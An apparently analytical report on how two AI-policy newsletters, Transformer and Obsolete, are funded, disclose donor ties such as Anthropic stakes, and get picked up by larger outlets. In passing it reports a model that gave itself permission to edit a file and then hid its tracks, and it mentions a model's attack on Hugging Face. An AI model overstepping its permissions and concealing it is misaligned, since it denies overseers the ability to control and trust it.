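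The first grant also shows that money for AI journalism doesn't always pay for more original reporting. *Machine Gods* comes out twice a week, and unless a production team does most of the work, it will take some of the time Newton freed for investigations by cutting back Platformer's columns. The grant could still be worthwhile, because the show may reach many more people than a newsletter exclusive.

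Newsletters that do get a grant will have to replace the money when it runs out. A writer who uses $130,000 to hire someone has about a year to find another $130,000, which means 750 new paying readers at $200 a subscription. Tarbell's small grants avoid this problem because they pay for a particular story and end when the story is done.

### One large donor or many small payers

A newsletter with one large donor can lose most of its income if that donor stops giving. Excluding Coefficient's grants and the returned gifts, the database shows Tarbell receiving about $2.9 million over five years, or $570,000 a year. That is probably less than Transformer alone costs, and Tarbell also pays for fellows and other programmes. A grant from Tarbell's new fund wouldn't protect a newsletter that already relied on Coefficient, since most of Tarbell's money comes from Coefficient too.

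A foundation can also change its priorities for reasons unrelated to journalism. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of AI safety money, which could reach $40 billion a year, depends on two stock market listings. If the listings go well, newsletters may get grants more easily, but some of the money would come from the rising value of AI companies. A fall in AI shares could reduce funding for reporting on the industry just as the companies came under pressure to cut corners.

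Having one dominant donor also makes it harder to give money back. Tarbell could afford to return the Manifund donations because they were about 0.1% of everything it had received. If it ever objected as strongly to something Coefficient did, it would have to close programmes to return that money. Some critics go further and argue that the donors' money influences coverage.

Subscriptions are a safer source of income because no single reader can threaten the newsletter by leaving. If it has 1,500 subscribers, each provides less than 0.1% of the income. Cancellations also tend to come gradually, which gives the writer time to respond.

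Relying on subscribers is risky because they may want something other than original reporting, as the like counts on both newsletters suggest. A writer who needs 750 paying readers will notice which articles bring them in. Exclusives are also hard to sell, because other outlets can report the main finding for free within hours. Opinion and explanation are harder to copy, since people pay for a particular writer.

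Newton's paying subscribers told him they cared more about quality than quantity, which is the best evidence against this worry. But he had built a large following before he cut back his columns. A new newsletter that published one investigation a month would have trouble persuading strangers to pay for it.

Some of Tarbell's supporters don't think it should look very hard for other donors. Marcus Abramovitch, who gave it $7,500, wrote in a review reproduced by Manifund that he disliked both its efforts to raise money from outside Open Philanthropy and its matching campaign, calling them "a sort of tragedy of the commons". He presumably thought Open Philanthropy would have paid anyway, so other donors' money would do more good elsewhere. This reasoning makes sense for a charity that buys vaccines but is weaker for a publisher, because a newsletter is worth more to readers if it could survive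 without its main donor.

In another review on the same page, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the field needed much more investment. He saw more tech reporting every day and never ran short of material. But he writes commentary on published news, so he would notice a shortage of articles more easily than a shortage of investigations.

Grants are the better main source of income for the reporting that Transformer does best. Its articles on American Resolve's tax returns and the UK's AI Security Institute were useful to a small number of officials and reporters, few of whom would have paid for them individually. Finding a second large donor would reduce its dependence on Coefficient far more than charging readers would. Tallinn's grant to Tarbell in September 2026 was nearly enough to run Transformer for a year, though it also has to support Tarbell's other work. Savings equal to a year's costs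 would give the newsletter time to replace a donor that left.

Lovely already has the variety of income that Transformer lacks, but most of it comes from work other than writing Obsolete, so the newsletter depends on how much time that work leaves him. An unconditional grant of $130,000 a year would probably help its reporting more than any increase in readers it could realistically expect.

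## Ties to the AI safety community and how to disclose them

Donors who worry about advanced AI provide most of Transformer's funding and some of Obsolete's. Donations are the easiest tie to the AI safety community for readers to look up. But reporters may also have worked in that community, have friends there or agree with it, and these ties can shape a story too.

### Money, jobs, friends and beliefs

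A donor can stop paying, so a newsletter has a reason not to offend its donors even if they never complain. At Transformer, this affects more than stories about its main funder, Coefficient Giving. Transformer's March 2026 feature *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient has acknowledged holding "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Many of the researchers and nonprofits that Transformer writes about therefore probably get money from Coefficient too.

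Hashim is the clearest case of past employment. As head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, he was responsible for presenting the effective altruism movement to the press and public. A former job no longer provides income, but people keep the contacts and habits of thought they formed there. None of the other five people on Transformer's staff page lists a job at an AI safety group. People also move from journalism into the AI safety community. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient's communications director, used to be executive editor of TIME, which has hosted four reporters on Tarbell fellowships.

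Friendships are much harder to see. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has written that many of its employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community". Karnofsky himself co-founded Coefficient and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. A reporter who spends years on this beat in San Francisco or London will probably become friends with some of these people. Outsiders can't tell which ones, because Transformer doesn't disclose its reporters' friendships.

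Transformer states its core views openly. It believes there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing transformative AI, and a chance that the technology could pose risks to society as a whole. It doesn't claim to know how likely this is or when it might happen. These claims are modest, but they affect who works there. Even the April 2026 advertisement for a head of audience, who does no reporting, asked for someone who takes the possibility of transformative AI seriously (Transformer), which probably deterred people who think the idea is marketing.

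Donors can influence coverage without suggesting stories if they pay reporters who share their beliefs and would choose those stories anyway. *The case for journalism on AI*, written by a Tarbell employee for effective altruists, argues for funding AI reporters who could, for example, investigate whether labs keep their voluntary commitments. Lovely later did this with Anthropic's promise about ASL-4, presumably because he thought it was a good story.

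### Transformer's rules and Obsolete's notice

Transformer publishes rules for most of these ties.

| Tie | Rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse at an AI company | The reporter can't cover that company, and must disclose the tie when covering its competitors or the industry | Nothing specific about spouses at nonprofits, donors or government agencies |
| Shares | Staff can't own or bet on individual stocks in companies they cover, or own AI funds | Broad index funds are allowed |
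| Funders | Disclosed in stories about them or interviews with their employees | Companies the funders have invested in, and other groups they support |
| Friends | Not disclosed | All friendships, however close |
| Former employers | No rule | Depends on readers checking the staff page |
| Freelancers' conflicts | The freelancer must tell the editor | Readers find out only if the editor decides to tell them |

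The rule about spouses doesn't cover competitors of the company whose shares they own. A reporter whose husband has shares in OpenAI couldn't write about OpenAI but could write about Anthropic, and a damaging story about Anthropic might help the family just as much as a flattering one about OpenAI. Disclosing the shares helps, but assigning the story to someone else would be safer. Transformer has only two people with the title of reporter, so it may not always have that choice.

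Newsletters have decent reasons not to disclose their reporters' friendships. Nobody can define exactly when a friendly source becomes a friend, and naming a reporter's friends at a lab could help the lab find out who has been leaking. But a close friend can matter more to a reporter than a few hundred dollars of stock, which Transformer bans. Transformer could stop reporters from covering close friends without publishing any names. The reporter would only have to tell an editor, as freelancers already do with their conflicts.

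In its two-sentence funding notice, Obsolete names JueYan Zhang and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and claims "complete editorial independence". Readers can at least tell from the fund's name what kind of donor it is. But they can't learn from the notice who Zhang is or what else the fund pays for, and Lovely has published no rule about shares, relationships or friends.

A writer working alone doesn't need a staff policy, because only one person's ties matter. Lovely could use one paragraph to list his investments, past jobs, relevant memberships and closest connections to the labs. When he covered the open letter against OpenAI's restructuring in April 2025, he disclosed his ties to two organisations connected with its main authors. That was more useful than a general notice because readers saw it in the article it concerned.

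### Whether the disclosures appear

Transformer's March 2026 feature is a good test of the newsletter's promise to disclose its funders, because the feature mentions several of them while discussing where Anthropic employees might donate.

| Person or group in the feature | Tie to Transformer | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Main funder | Disclosed |
| Jeff Kaufman, a biosecurity researcher | Donated to Tarbell | Disclosed |
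| Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors | Donated to Tarbell | Disclosed in an update on 12 March |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Coefficient's biggest funder | His role at Coefficient, but not his investment in Anthropic |
| The effective altruism movement | Hashim's former employer supports it | Hashim's old job isn't mentioned |

The feature included the promised disclosures for Coefficient and Kaufman from the start, but the one for Longview was added later. Leaving out Longview was probably a simple mistake. Tarbell has well over a dozen past and present donors, and Manifund's database of its grants doesn't include Longview. An editor could prevent such mistakes by searching each draft for every name on Tarbell's donor list, which would take a few minutes.

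No rule covered Hashim's old job, and he may not have worked on the feature. But the feature describes effective altruism as a social and ideological movement and quotes several of its critics, so readers would reasonably want to know that the newsletter's editor once spoke for the movement.

Two other articles also included disclosures. One was Lovely's article on the open letter. In the other, Hashim printed Nathan Leamer's accusation that Transformer's funders were on an ideological crusade, and linked to the donor list. The ties in all three articles were hard to miss, so these examples show that both newsletters disclose obvious conflicts, but not how often they overlook less obvious ones.

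### Donors' shares in Anthropic

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to Forbes. Jaan Tallinn, Tarbell's second-largest donor, led that round. So the two people behind nearly all of Tarbell's recorded income were early investors in a company that Transformer covers every week.

In early 2025 Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle. Coacci (2025) reported in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that the vehicle would reinvest the returns. Tuna told Forbes that the couple wanted to put any large profit back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

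This removes the worry that the couple might use their giving to make themselves richer. But if Anthropic does well, they will have more to give away, which could benefit organisations that depend on them, including Transformer, which does so indirectly.

The stake has also become much more important. Forbes's late-2025 estimate of $500 million was about 2% of the roughly $21 billion combined wealth of the couple and their foundation, Good Ventures. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026. If Forbes's estimate matched the earlier valuation, the stake was worth about $3 billion by the time Transformer published its feature, ignoring any dilution. In a post on X that September, Bass (2026), a critic of the AI safety community, put it at over $7.7 billion and claimed that it made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. Nobody has confirmed those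 figures. However, the New York Times also expected the stake to be worth billions when Anthropic went public in November, according to an extract posted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

The same extract gives reason to doubt that Moskovitz wants good publicity for Anthropic. He had been a non-voting observer on its board, but had also posted repeatedly that Anthropic and AI in general were advancing too fast for society to control. A donor with those views might welcome critical reporting on the company.

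Transformer doesn't mention the stake on either of the pages where it explains its funding. The March feature doesn't either, though it compares Moskovitz's wealth with what Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away and discusses whether groups funded by Anthropic employees can judge the company fairly. The feature was an obvious place to disclose that Transformer's own money comes largely from an Anthropic investor. Transformer bars its reporters from owning any Anthropic shares, so it clearly thinks such holdings can affect coverage, or at least appear to. Adding a sentence about the stake to the funding statement would fix most of this.

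Tarbell's donation rules have a similar gap, because they don't cover investors in AI companies. According to a footnote in the feature, Tarbell doesn't take money from companies that develop frontier AI and doesn't currently take personal donations from their employees. It also refuses anonymous gifts above $10,000, according to its page on the donation site Every.org. These rules would still let an early investor in Anthropic give Tarbell millions of dollars, though they bar an Anthropic engineer from giving $100.

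Employees' money might also reach Tarbell indirectly. Coefficient now lets outside donors pay into its AI safety fund, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes it as a favourite of Anthropic executives. If those executives give to Coefficient, which then gives to Tarbell, the ban on employees' donations will have little effect unless Coefficient and Tarbell agree to keep that money separate.

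Obsolete has a smaller connection of the same kind. In 2024 the Omidyar Network, where Lovely has been a reporter in residence, spent $1.5 million on Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. Obsolete's About page mentions the residency but not the shares. Omidyar Network praised Anthropic's transparency and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when it announced the purchase. In a May 2025 exclusive, Lovely accused Anthropic of backpedalling and the trust of missing a deadline, so the connection doesn't seem to have softened his coverage.

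### What critics objected to

In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had issued legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the reporter and that the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story, helped fund Tarbell. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that NBC then added a disclosure without announcing it.

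OpenAI was right about the disclosure. The institute had provided only about 1% of Tarbell's recorded income, but it was one of the story's alleged victims, so readers should have known about the funding. The complaint didn't show that anything in the story was false. Tani wrote that OpenAI was frustrated with who had paid for the reporting, not with the reporting itself.

The Washington Examiner made a broader accusation in November 2025, after reviewing articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows. It found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects, and that many of their angles were popular with effective altruists. It argued that the funding amplifies these views by giving newsrooms that are short of money a free reporter. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before announcing major layoffs.

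The point about free reporters is good because a newsroom that can't afford its own AI reporter may end up covering whatever interests Tarbell's. The review of the articles is weaker. The Examiner gave no count of articles by subject and didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, who also write a lot about safety and regulation. Its examples included cheating, bigotry in AI models, deepfakes and the energy use of data centres, which aren't effective altruists' main concerns. It also acknowledged that negative headlines attract more readers, which would explain some of the pattern without any donor influence.

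Tani's own argument was mainly about trust. He accepted that fellows had produced real scoops, some of them positive about AI and some critical of OpenAI or Anthropic. But trust in the media was at a record low, and he thought editors should hesitate before accepting journalists paid by a group with an ideological point of view on such an important story. Accurate articles don't answer this argument, because readers may distrust a newsroom for the arrangement alone. (Semafor had briefly had a Tarbell fellow itself, and ended the agreement without publishing any of their work.)

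All three objections are about fellows in large newsrooms, not about Transformer or Obsolete. Fellows take a three-month course and then spend nine months at an outlet such as TIME or CBS News, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. The outlet's editors choose and edit the fellows' stories, and can refuse to publish them.

Transformer has no such outside editor. Tarbell publishes it and handles its recruitment, and Hashim is on Tarbell's leadership team. Fewer people could block a funder's influence at Transformer than at NBC, so the worry about independence applies more to Transformer. Tani's worry about misleading readers applies less, because Transformer's readers can easily find out its views and who pays for it, while someone reading an NBC story has no reason to suspect that an outside group paid the reporter.

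Bass made the most sweeping accusation. He argued that Tarbell and others who warn about AI depend on the rising value of Anthropic's stock, and that frightening coverage helps Anthropic by creating hype and demand for regulation. The financial link is real, though Bass gave no example of it changing a story. His theory is also hard to test, because a soft story about Anthropic would count as protection and a harsh one about the dangers of its models would count as hype.

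### How Tarbell and its supporters reply

Tarbell's main answer is its firewall, a rule that funders have no say in what is reported. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, told Tani that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Bajekal said Coefficient had no involvement in coverage decisions. Transformer makes a similar promise and adds that its funders don't review or influence its articles.

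There is no evidence that any of these promises is false. But a firewall only stops a funder from interfering with what a newsletter publishes. The critics' more plausible worry is that Coefficient chooses to fund newsletters whose core views are already close to its own, so it doesn't need to read their drafts.

*Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, a post by an employee, says that Tarbell often funds reporting it disagrees with, because it is probably wrong about some things and would never find out otherwise. If it placed only journalists worried about human extinction, the post says, people would accuse it of manipulating the press, "and they'd be right!" Outsiders can check whether Tarbell does this by looking at the range of work it funds. Oddly, the Examiner's list of subjects is some of the best evidence that Tarbell's fellows do vary. Transformer hires people who share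 its mission, so it can't use this defence as easily, though it does publish outside opinion pieces.

Crosson also said it was telling that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its factual findings. Accuracy does matter more than funding in deciding whether to believe a particular story. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote on Manifund that Tarbell's journalists usually made far fewer factual errors than others who had interviewed him, and asked critical questions about the limits of his work. He is well placed to judge their accuracy because he knows the research they were describing. But he was explaining why he had recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, and critics think these reporters treat sources like him too kindly.

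Critical coverage of the newsletters' own side is better evidence of independence. Transformer's March feature warned of "group think" among donors and quoted the head of PauseAI US, who had accused Coefficient, Transformer's main funder, of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". One reader commented that the article seemed to be looking for reasons to worry about charitable giving. Transformer also exposed the payment that Public First Action, the Anthropic-funded political group, routed through a Latino-focused PAC in Colorado.

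A critical story about a lab is weaker evidence of a newsletter's independence when the lab published the findings itself. In April 2026 Transformer ran Celia Ford's article "Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules — and tries to hide it", which described how Anthropic's Mythos model gave itself permission to edit a file and then covered its tracks. The story was unflattering, but its findings came from Anthropic's own publication. Running a story that Anthropic would have preferred to keep quiet, like Lovely's on its dropped commitment, is a harder test of independence.

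Supporters can also point out that AI companies spend heavily on the media. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, reportedly for "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, many times Tarbell's total recorded funding. Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, said the agreement included a commitment to editorial independence. He argued that the show would be more effective the more independent people understood it to be.

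Tom Rubin, who handles OpenAI's content partnerships, told Axios that the company's grants for local news "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society", so OpenAI also funds journalism in the hope of showing that its view of AI is right.

OpenAI has a harder time objecting to funding as such because it asks people to trust the same kind of promise that Tarbell makes. But that doesn't make Transformer more independent. A reader who doubts that TBPN will investigate OpenAI properly can reasonably ask how hard Transformer would investigate Coefficient.

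### What would count as bias

The critics have two theories, which predict different coverage. If donors were buying protection, the newsletters would go easy on Anthropic, Coefficient and other groups close to them. If shared belief were the problem, the newsletters would overstate the dangers of AI and the faults of every lab, including Anthropic, and ask too few questions of people who want regulation.

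Favouritism would show most obviously in a newsletter's choice of stories, but simple counts are misleading. Seven of Lovely's eleven pieces of original reporting are about OpenAI and two are about Anthropic, but of the two companies, only OpenAI was trying to end nonprofit control at the time. A fairer test is whether the newsletter covered both companies when they did the same thing, such as weakening a safety commitment. Lovely reported on Anthropic's ASL-4 promise and on OpenAI's changes to its Preparedness team within about six weeks of each other, and was hard on both companies.

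Tone is easier to compare when two groups have behaved similarly. Hashim and Lovely accused Andreessen Horowitz of lying when the evidence mostly showed only that its claims were false. Transformer wrote that a safety group "hid" its spending in Colorado, which was harsh but better supported. Transformer's SB 1047 articles checked only the opponents' claims, so they don't show how it would describe a false claim by a supporter of regulation.

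These errors do not look like bias toward Anthropic or safety groups, because they don't consistently help the same side. Lovely overstated the case against OpenAI when he wrote that it had "admitted" its nonprofit would lose power, and against Anthropic when he suggested it had broken a requirement still in force. Transformer erred in both directions. It exaggerated how many companies were trying to kill SB 1047, but it also underestimated Public First Action by calling it a possible paper tiger. The day after it added the Longview disclosure to its March feature, it corrected the article to include more about the donation rules of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

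The omissions are more one-sided. *Lies and deception* faulted Fei-Fei Li for an undisclosed interest but left out Dan Hendrycks's. It also left out Andreessen Horowitz's legal objections. Transformer traced the careers of people on the industry's side in the midterms but not of those who run Public First Action. Transformer also hasn't disclosed on its funding pages that its main funder's money comes partly from Anthropic.

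These examples fit the theory of shared belief better than the theory of bought protection. The sample is small, and some of the omissions may have been due to a lack of time. But omissions are the kind of bias that a firewall can't prevent and readers are least likely to notice. Before publishing a story about a fight over regulation, Transformer could ask someone who disagrees with the AI safety community and isn't quoted in the story what it has left out.

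## How larger outlets take up the reporting

A newsletter story can reach nonsubscribers in several ways. Another outlet may report the same facts, with or without crediting the newsletter. The writer may sell a version to a magazine or repost it on a forum. An official may act on the story even if no other outlet covers it.

### An exclusive that Axios credited

On 11 December 2025, Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported that Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the text of her state's AI bill with that of California's. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) covered the proposal the same day and said the news "was first reported in Transformer".

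Axios also did its own reporting. It attributed some details, including a weaker rule on disclosing catastrophic risks, to an unnamed person, and it printed a statement from Hochul's spokesperson. This kind of pickup helps readers judge the original story because a second newsroom sought and found confirmation. An article that only repeated Transformer's account would have added readers but no evidence. But the unnamed person could have been one of Transformer's sources, in which case the two reports partly depend on the same account.

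The story was also easy for another outlet to use because its main finding fits in one sentence, Hochul still had to decide on the bill, and Leading the Future had launched an attack ad about it that week.

### Eight stories and who followed them

Few of the newsletters' other stories did as well. In the table, an outlet counts as having a story independently if it had its own source or document for the central fact. "None known" doesn't rule out a follow-up, since a reporter can use a newsletter's finding without leaving any sign of it.

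| Story | First published | First larger outlet on the subject | Credit to the newsletter | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying against SB 1047 | Transformer, summer 2024 | Fortune, 15 July 2024 | None known | Probably |
| False claims about SB 1047 | Transformer, between the August amendments and the veto | The Nation, 15 August 2024, before the newsletter | None | Yes, but Lovely worked on both |
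| Candela's move at OpenAI | Obsolete, 15 April 2025 | None known | – | – |
| OpenAI's letter to California's attorney general | Obsolete, 17 May 2025 | None known | – | – |
| Anthropic's safety commitments | Obsolete, 22 May 2025 | None known | – | – |
| Anthropic's copyright risk | Obsolete, 25 July 2025 | Los Angeles Times, the same morning | None known | Almost certainly |
| American Resolve | Transformer, 29 January 2026 | None known | – | – |
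| Build American AI's supporters | Transformer, mid-March 2026 | None known, though Axios had reported the group's claim in February | – | – |

Fortune (2024) covered the fight over SB 1047 at about the time Transformer published its article on the lobbying, and either could have come first. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were campaigning in public, so Fortune didn't need a newsletter to learn about their campaign. Fortune also reported that Dan Hendrycks ran a nonprofit funded by Open Philanthropy, a detail that Hashim and Lovely later left out. In August, The Markup used letters about the bill from Meta, Google and more than 130 startup founders, whereas Transformer had relied partly on trade group memberships.

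The memberships turned up again in The Nation, where Lovely pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet. He credited the New York Times, Politico and Vox for other facts but didn't mention Transformer. He may have looked up TechNet's members himself, in which case he had no need to credit Transformer, but readers can't tell whether he did.

*Lies and deception*, the second SB 1047 article, came after a larger outlet had published much of the same material. Lovely had already quoted the bill's definition of reasonable assurance, disputed the claim about open-source AI and reported Andreessen Horowitz's investment in Fei-Fei Li's company in an article for The Nation. The newsletter mainly added the chain of politicians and companies citing one another.

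Brookings corrected several of the same claims two days before the veto, without naming either newsletter in its text. It quoted the letter in which Wiener had answered the two investors, which Transformer had also quoted in its first article on the bill. The similarity doesn't show that Brookings borrowed from the newsletters, because writers who check the same false claim against the same bill and letter will produce similar articles.

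Lovely's article on Anthropic's copyright risk is the best example of several outlets separately taking the same angle. Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, warned of "business-ending" liability on the day Judge Alsup let authors sue as a class. Five days later, The Capitol Forum's *Anthropic Facing Massive Potential Damages in Newly Certified Copyright Class Action* (2025) quoted Lee calling the decision "a huge deal".

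Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit* followed three days later. Lovely wrote that, outside the legal and publishing press, only Reuters and The Verge had covered the decision, and that neither had discussed the threat to Anthropic's survival. He soon added a note because the Los Angeles Times had run a column early that morning about a possible trillion-dollar judgment. The columnist must have started work before Lovely published.

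Nolan (2025) covered the story for Fortune on 28 July in *A copyright lawsuit over pirated books could result in ‘business-ending’ damages*. Obsolete's headline had also used "business-ending", which Nolan credited to Lee's blog. She could have found the blog through Obsolete, through another outlet or by following the case, and crediting Lee was correct whichever way she found it. Transformer's *Anthropic’s piracy could make its copyright battle existential* also covered the risk, so the two newsletters overlapped.

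Transformer's article on Build American AI followed up a February exclusive in Axios, which reported the group's claim to have 500,000 supporters. Irwin looked into how the group had found them. Transformer noted that by the time her article ran, leaders of the super PAC were telling Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, that the number was close to a million. Larger outlets thus gave the group two chances to publicise its list, but none is known to have reported Irwin's finding about the ads.

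WIRED's May story about the same group got a faster response. Within days, The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, called it a "bombshell". WIRED had a different finding and its own evidence, so it wasn't picking up Transformer's article. WIRED is far better known than Transformer, but that may not explain the faster response, because its story about secret payments to influencers was also more surprising than Transformer's about ads that collect email addresses.

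No larger outlet is known to have picked up the American Resolve story, but Transformer reused part of it. Its later article on the consultancy behind Leading the Future drew on Leamer's admission about the Digital First Project.

Other reporters had less reason to follow up on the three remaining stories. Candela had announced his move on LinkedIn, and Obsolete mainly added OpenAI's explanation of who had taken over the work. The Anthropic article competed with TIME's same-day report that Claude Opus 4 might help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI's letter was an exclusive, but its most important points concerned directors' duties under Delaware law, which are hard to explain in a short news story.

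### Tarbell's claim about citations

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism tells donors that Transformer has been cited by the New York Times, Politico, Semafor, the Financial Times and The Times of London. It gives no titles, dates or links, so donors can't check the claim or tell whether those outlets cited reporting or opinion.

The difference matters because "cited" could mean that a newspaper credited an exclusive, quoted Hashim's view of a bill, or linked to the weekly digest. Only the first shows that Transformer found something the newspaper didn't have. The fundraising page describes grants that Tarbell planned to make in 2025, so the citations probably date from before Transformer hired a team. At that time, Hashim wrote most of the newsletter, and much of his writing was commentary.

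The claim is plausible. Hashim told Filan in their interview that lots of journalists read the newsletter, and at least Axios has credited it since. But Tarbell could easily have supported the claim with evidence. The same page lists twelve stories that Tarbell helped fund and where each one ran. A similar list for Transformer, with links and a brief note on what each outlet used, would let donors check the claim. Until Tarbell publishes one, they should treat the claim as unconfirmed.

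Smaller publications credit Transformer too. *The Influence Machine*, an article in another Substack newsletter, attributes a point about Public First Action's anonymous donors to "a Transformer News investigation". That credit is generous, because the Transformer article didn't identify any of the donors.

### Lovely's articles for larger outlets

A freelancer can take a newsletter story directly to a larger outlet. Lovely has written several kinds of article for other outlets, and his site has a section for this work.

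| Outlet | Date | Subject | Type of article |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Nation | 15 August 2024 | The industry's campaign against SB 1047 | Reported argument |
| The Verge | 24 September 2024 | Hollywood's support for the bill | News |
| MIT Technology Review | December 2025 | What people worried about AI think now | Interviews |
| TIME | August 2026 | An OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face | Opinion |

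He also lists Bloomberg among the outlets he has written for.

He had room in The Nation for sources that the shorter newsletter article on SB 1047 lacked. He interviewed Wiener and two of the bill's co-sponsors, and quoted lobbyists and a researcher at a leading AI company, who said that safety colleagues were "annoyed" with Anthropic's letter asking for changes to the bill. The magazine says it has fact-checkers on staff, which Obsolete doesn't have.

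Its editors don't seem to have made him more cautious. The article says Andreessen Horowitz's founders and partners in its portfolio "brazenly lied" about the bill, which is at least as strong as the language in *Lies and deception*. So an editor at a larger outlet doesn't guarantee the restraint the newsletter needed. The difference in editing can also be smaller than it looks, since Obsolete credited two editors, Sid Mahanta and Ian MacDougall, on the Anthropic copyright article and thanked a friend for reviewing it.

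*Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* (Lovely, 2024), published in The Verge, reported on the bill's supporters six days before Newsom's deadline to sign or veto it. The timing was probably more valuable than the editing. The technology site could also put the story in front of many people who had never heard of Lovely's newsletter.

The MIT Technology Review article appeared during the months when Obsolete published little. According to Lovely's summary, it included interviews with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Helen Toner and others. Well-known people may be more willing to give interviews for a famous magazine, though some might have spoken to him anyway for his book. In August 2026, TIME ran his broad argument about the Hugging Face attack, and at about the same time Obsolete published his detailed analysis of the British institute's similar incident.

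Readers who discover Lovely this way may not discover Obsolete. The Nation's note about him names three magazines and newspapers but not the newsletter. His subscribers also show little interest in his outside work. Of the twelve posts on Obsolete's front page from late October 2025 to the end of September 2026, the two linking to TIME and MIT Technology Review had the fewest likes, with six and seven. Some subscribers may have clicked through without going back to like the post.

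Neither Lovely nor these outlets have said what he was paid, so outsiders can't compare his fees with the time he spent. The outlets also don't publish readership figures for individual articles, so a writer deciding where to send a story has to judge by an outlet's overall audience. That audience may be large but include few of the officials who read a specialist newsletter.

### Reposts on forums

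Lovely also posts the full text of some articles on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Posting there is free and immediate, and it keeps details that a news summary would drop. For example, the forum copy of Obsolete's article on Anthropic's commitments includes Lovely's disclosure that the Omidyar Network had both funded him and invested in Anthropic.

Forum readers can be good at checking technical stories. One pointed out under the Anthropic article that the company had weakened its security requirements about a week earlier. Someone replied with a link to a post on Lovely's X account and agreed that this was "a more significant walkback" than the one in the article. An expert reader had found the more important story, but only after publication, and it stayed in the comments.

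On LessWrong, readers of *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit* spent much of the discussion on why the judge in a case against Meta had reached a different result, which the article covered only briefly. One reader quoted the Meta ruling at length to show that the judge hadn't approved training on copyrighted books in general, and that the writers who sued had lost because they made the wrong arguments. When another reader worried that a large award could make AI training unworkable, someone answered that companies could still buy the books.

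One weakness of reposts is that a copy doesn't change when the original does. Obsolete's version of the copyright article now opens with a note about the $1.5 billion settlement, but the LessWrong copy doesn't have that note. The copy also says that the jury's decision "almost certainly" won't be the last word, while Obsolete's version says "probably". Someone who finds the copy through a search may not realise that a newer version exists.

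Summaries can also state an article's claims more strongly than the article does. The Effective Altruism Forum's staff posted an automatically generated summary above *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Lovely had written that five of the nonprofit's six safeguards were still at risk and that the sixth, the profit caps, would be removed. According to the summary, critics said that five of the six would be eliminated, including the caps. Lovely had also written that a passage in OpenAI's letter "suggests" the nonprofit would only have a licence to use the technology, but the summary used the word "clarifies" instead.

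Both forums mostly reach people who already follow AI safety, so reposting a story there brings it few new readers. It may also make the newsletter's audience look broader than it is, because the same person can read the article by email, comment on a forum and share it on X.

### Readers who act on a story

Sometimes the reporting reaches someone who can use it before it is published. When Lovely asked Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain about OpenAI's letter, Whitmer replied that he was glad to learn that the nonprofit would be able to hire and fire the new company's directors. His group was lobbying both attorneys general, and it could now spend less effort asking for that power and more on the directors' legal duties, whether or not another outlet covered the letter.

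Sources can also take a story to larger outlets themselves. That July, Orson Aguilar, who had sent Lovely the letter, co-wrote a commentary for CalMatters, *Why California's attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI* (2025). Aguilar didn't need Obsolete to reach a larger audience, since he had the letter and had been campaigning on the subject for months. Lovely's article and the commentary may both have helped keep pressure on the attorney general, but neither shows what he would have done without them.

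Hashim told Filan that "quite a lot of" policymakers read Transformer, and that the article on Andreessen Horowitz's claims had received a lot of attention. The bill failed despite that attention. Hashim would know the newsletter's reach better than most, but he also had good reason to emphasise it, and officials rarely say in public that a newsletter changed their mind.

People featured in an article are quicker to talk about it. AIWI, the whistleblower group, said on its website that Transformer's article about whistleblowing had featured it "prominently throughout". Such mentions can bring the newsletter a few new readers, but mainly when the article makes its subjects look good. Nathan Leamer, for example, had no reason to share the article about American Resolve.

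### Why credit is often missing

A reporter can leave out a credit without behaving badly. Nobody can own a fact, and many editors see no need to mention who published it first once their own reporter has confirmed it independently. If the story comes from a public document, the reporter will usually cite the document. For example, OpenAI's letter to the attorney general is now on a researcher's website, so a journalist can quote it without mentioning Obsolete.

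This is awkward for newsletters that work mainly from public records. Finding the right tax return or comparing two versions of a policy may have taken days, but another reporter can check the result in minutes and doesn't need to describe the search. Exclusives from confidential sources are harder to reproduce quickly, which may be one reason Axios credited the New York story.

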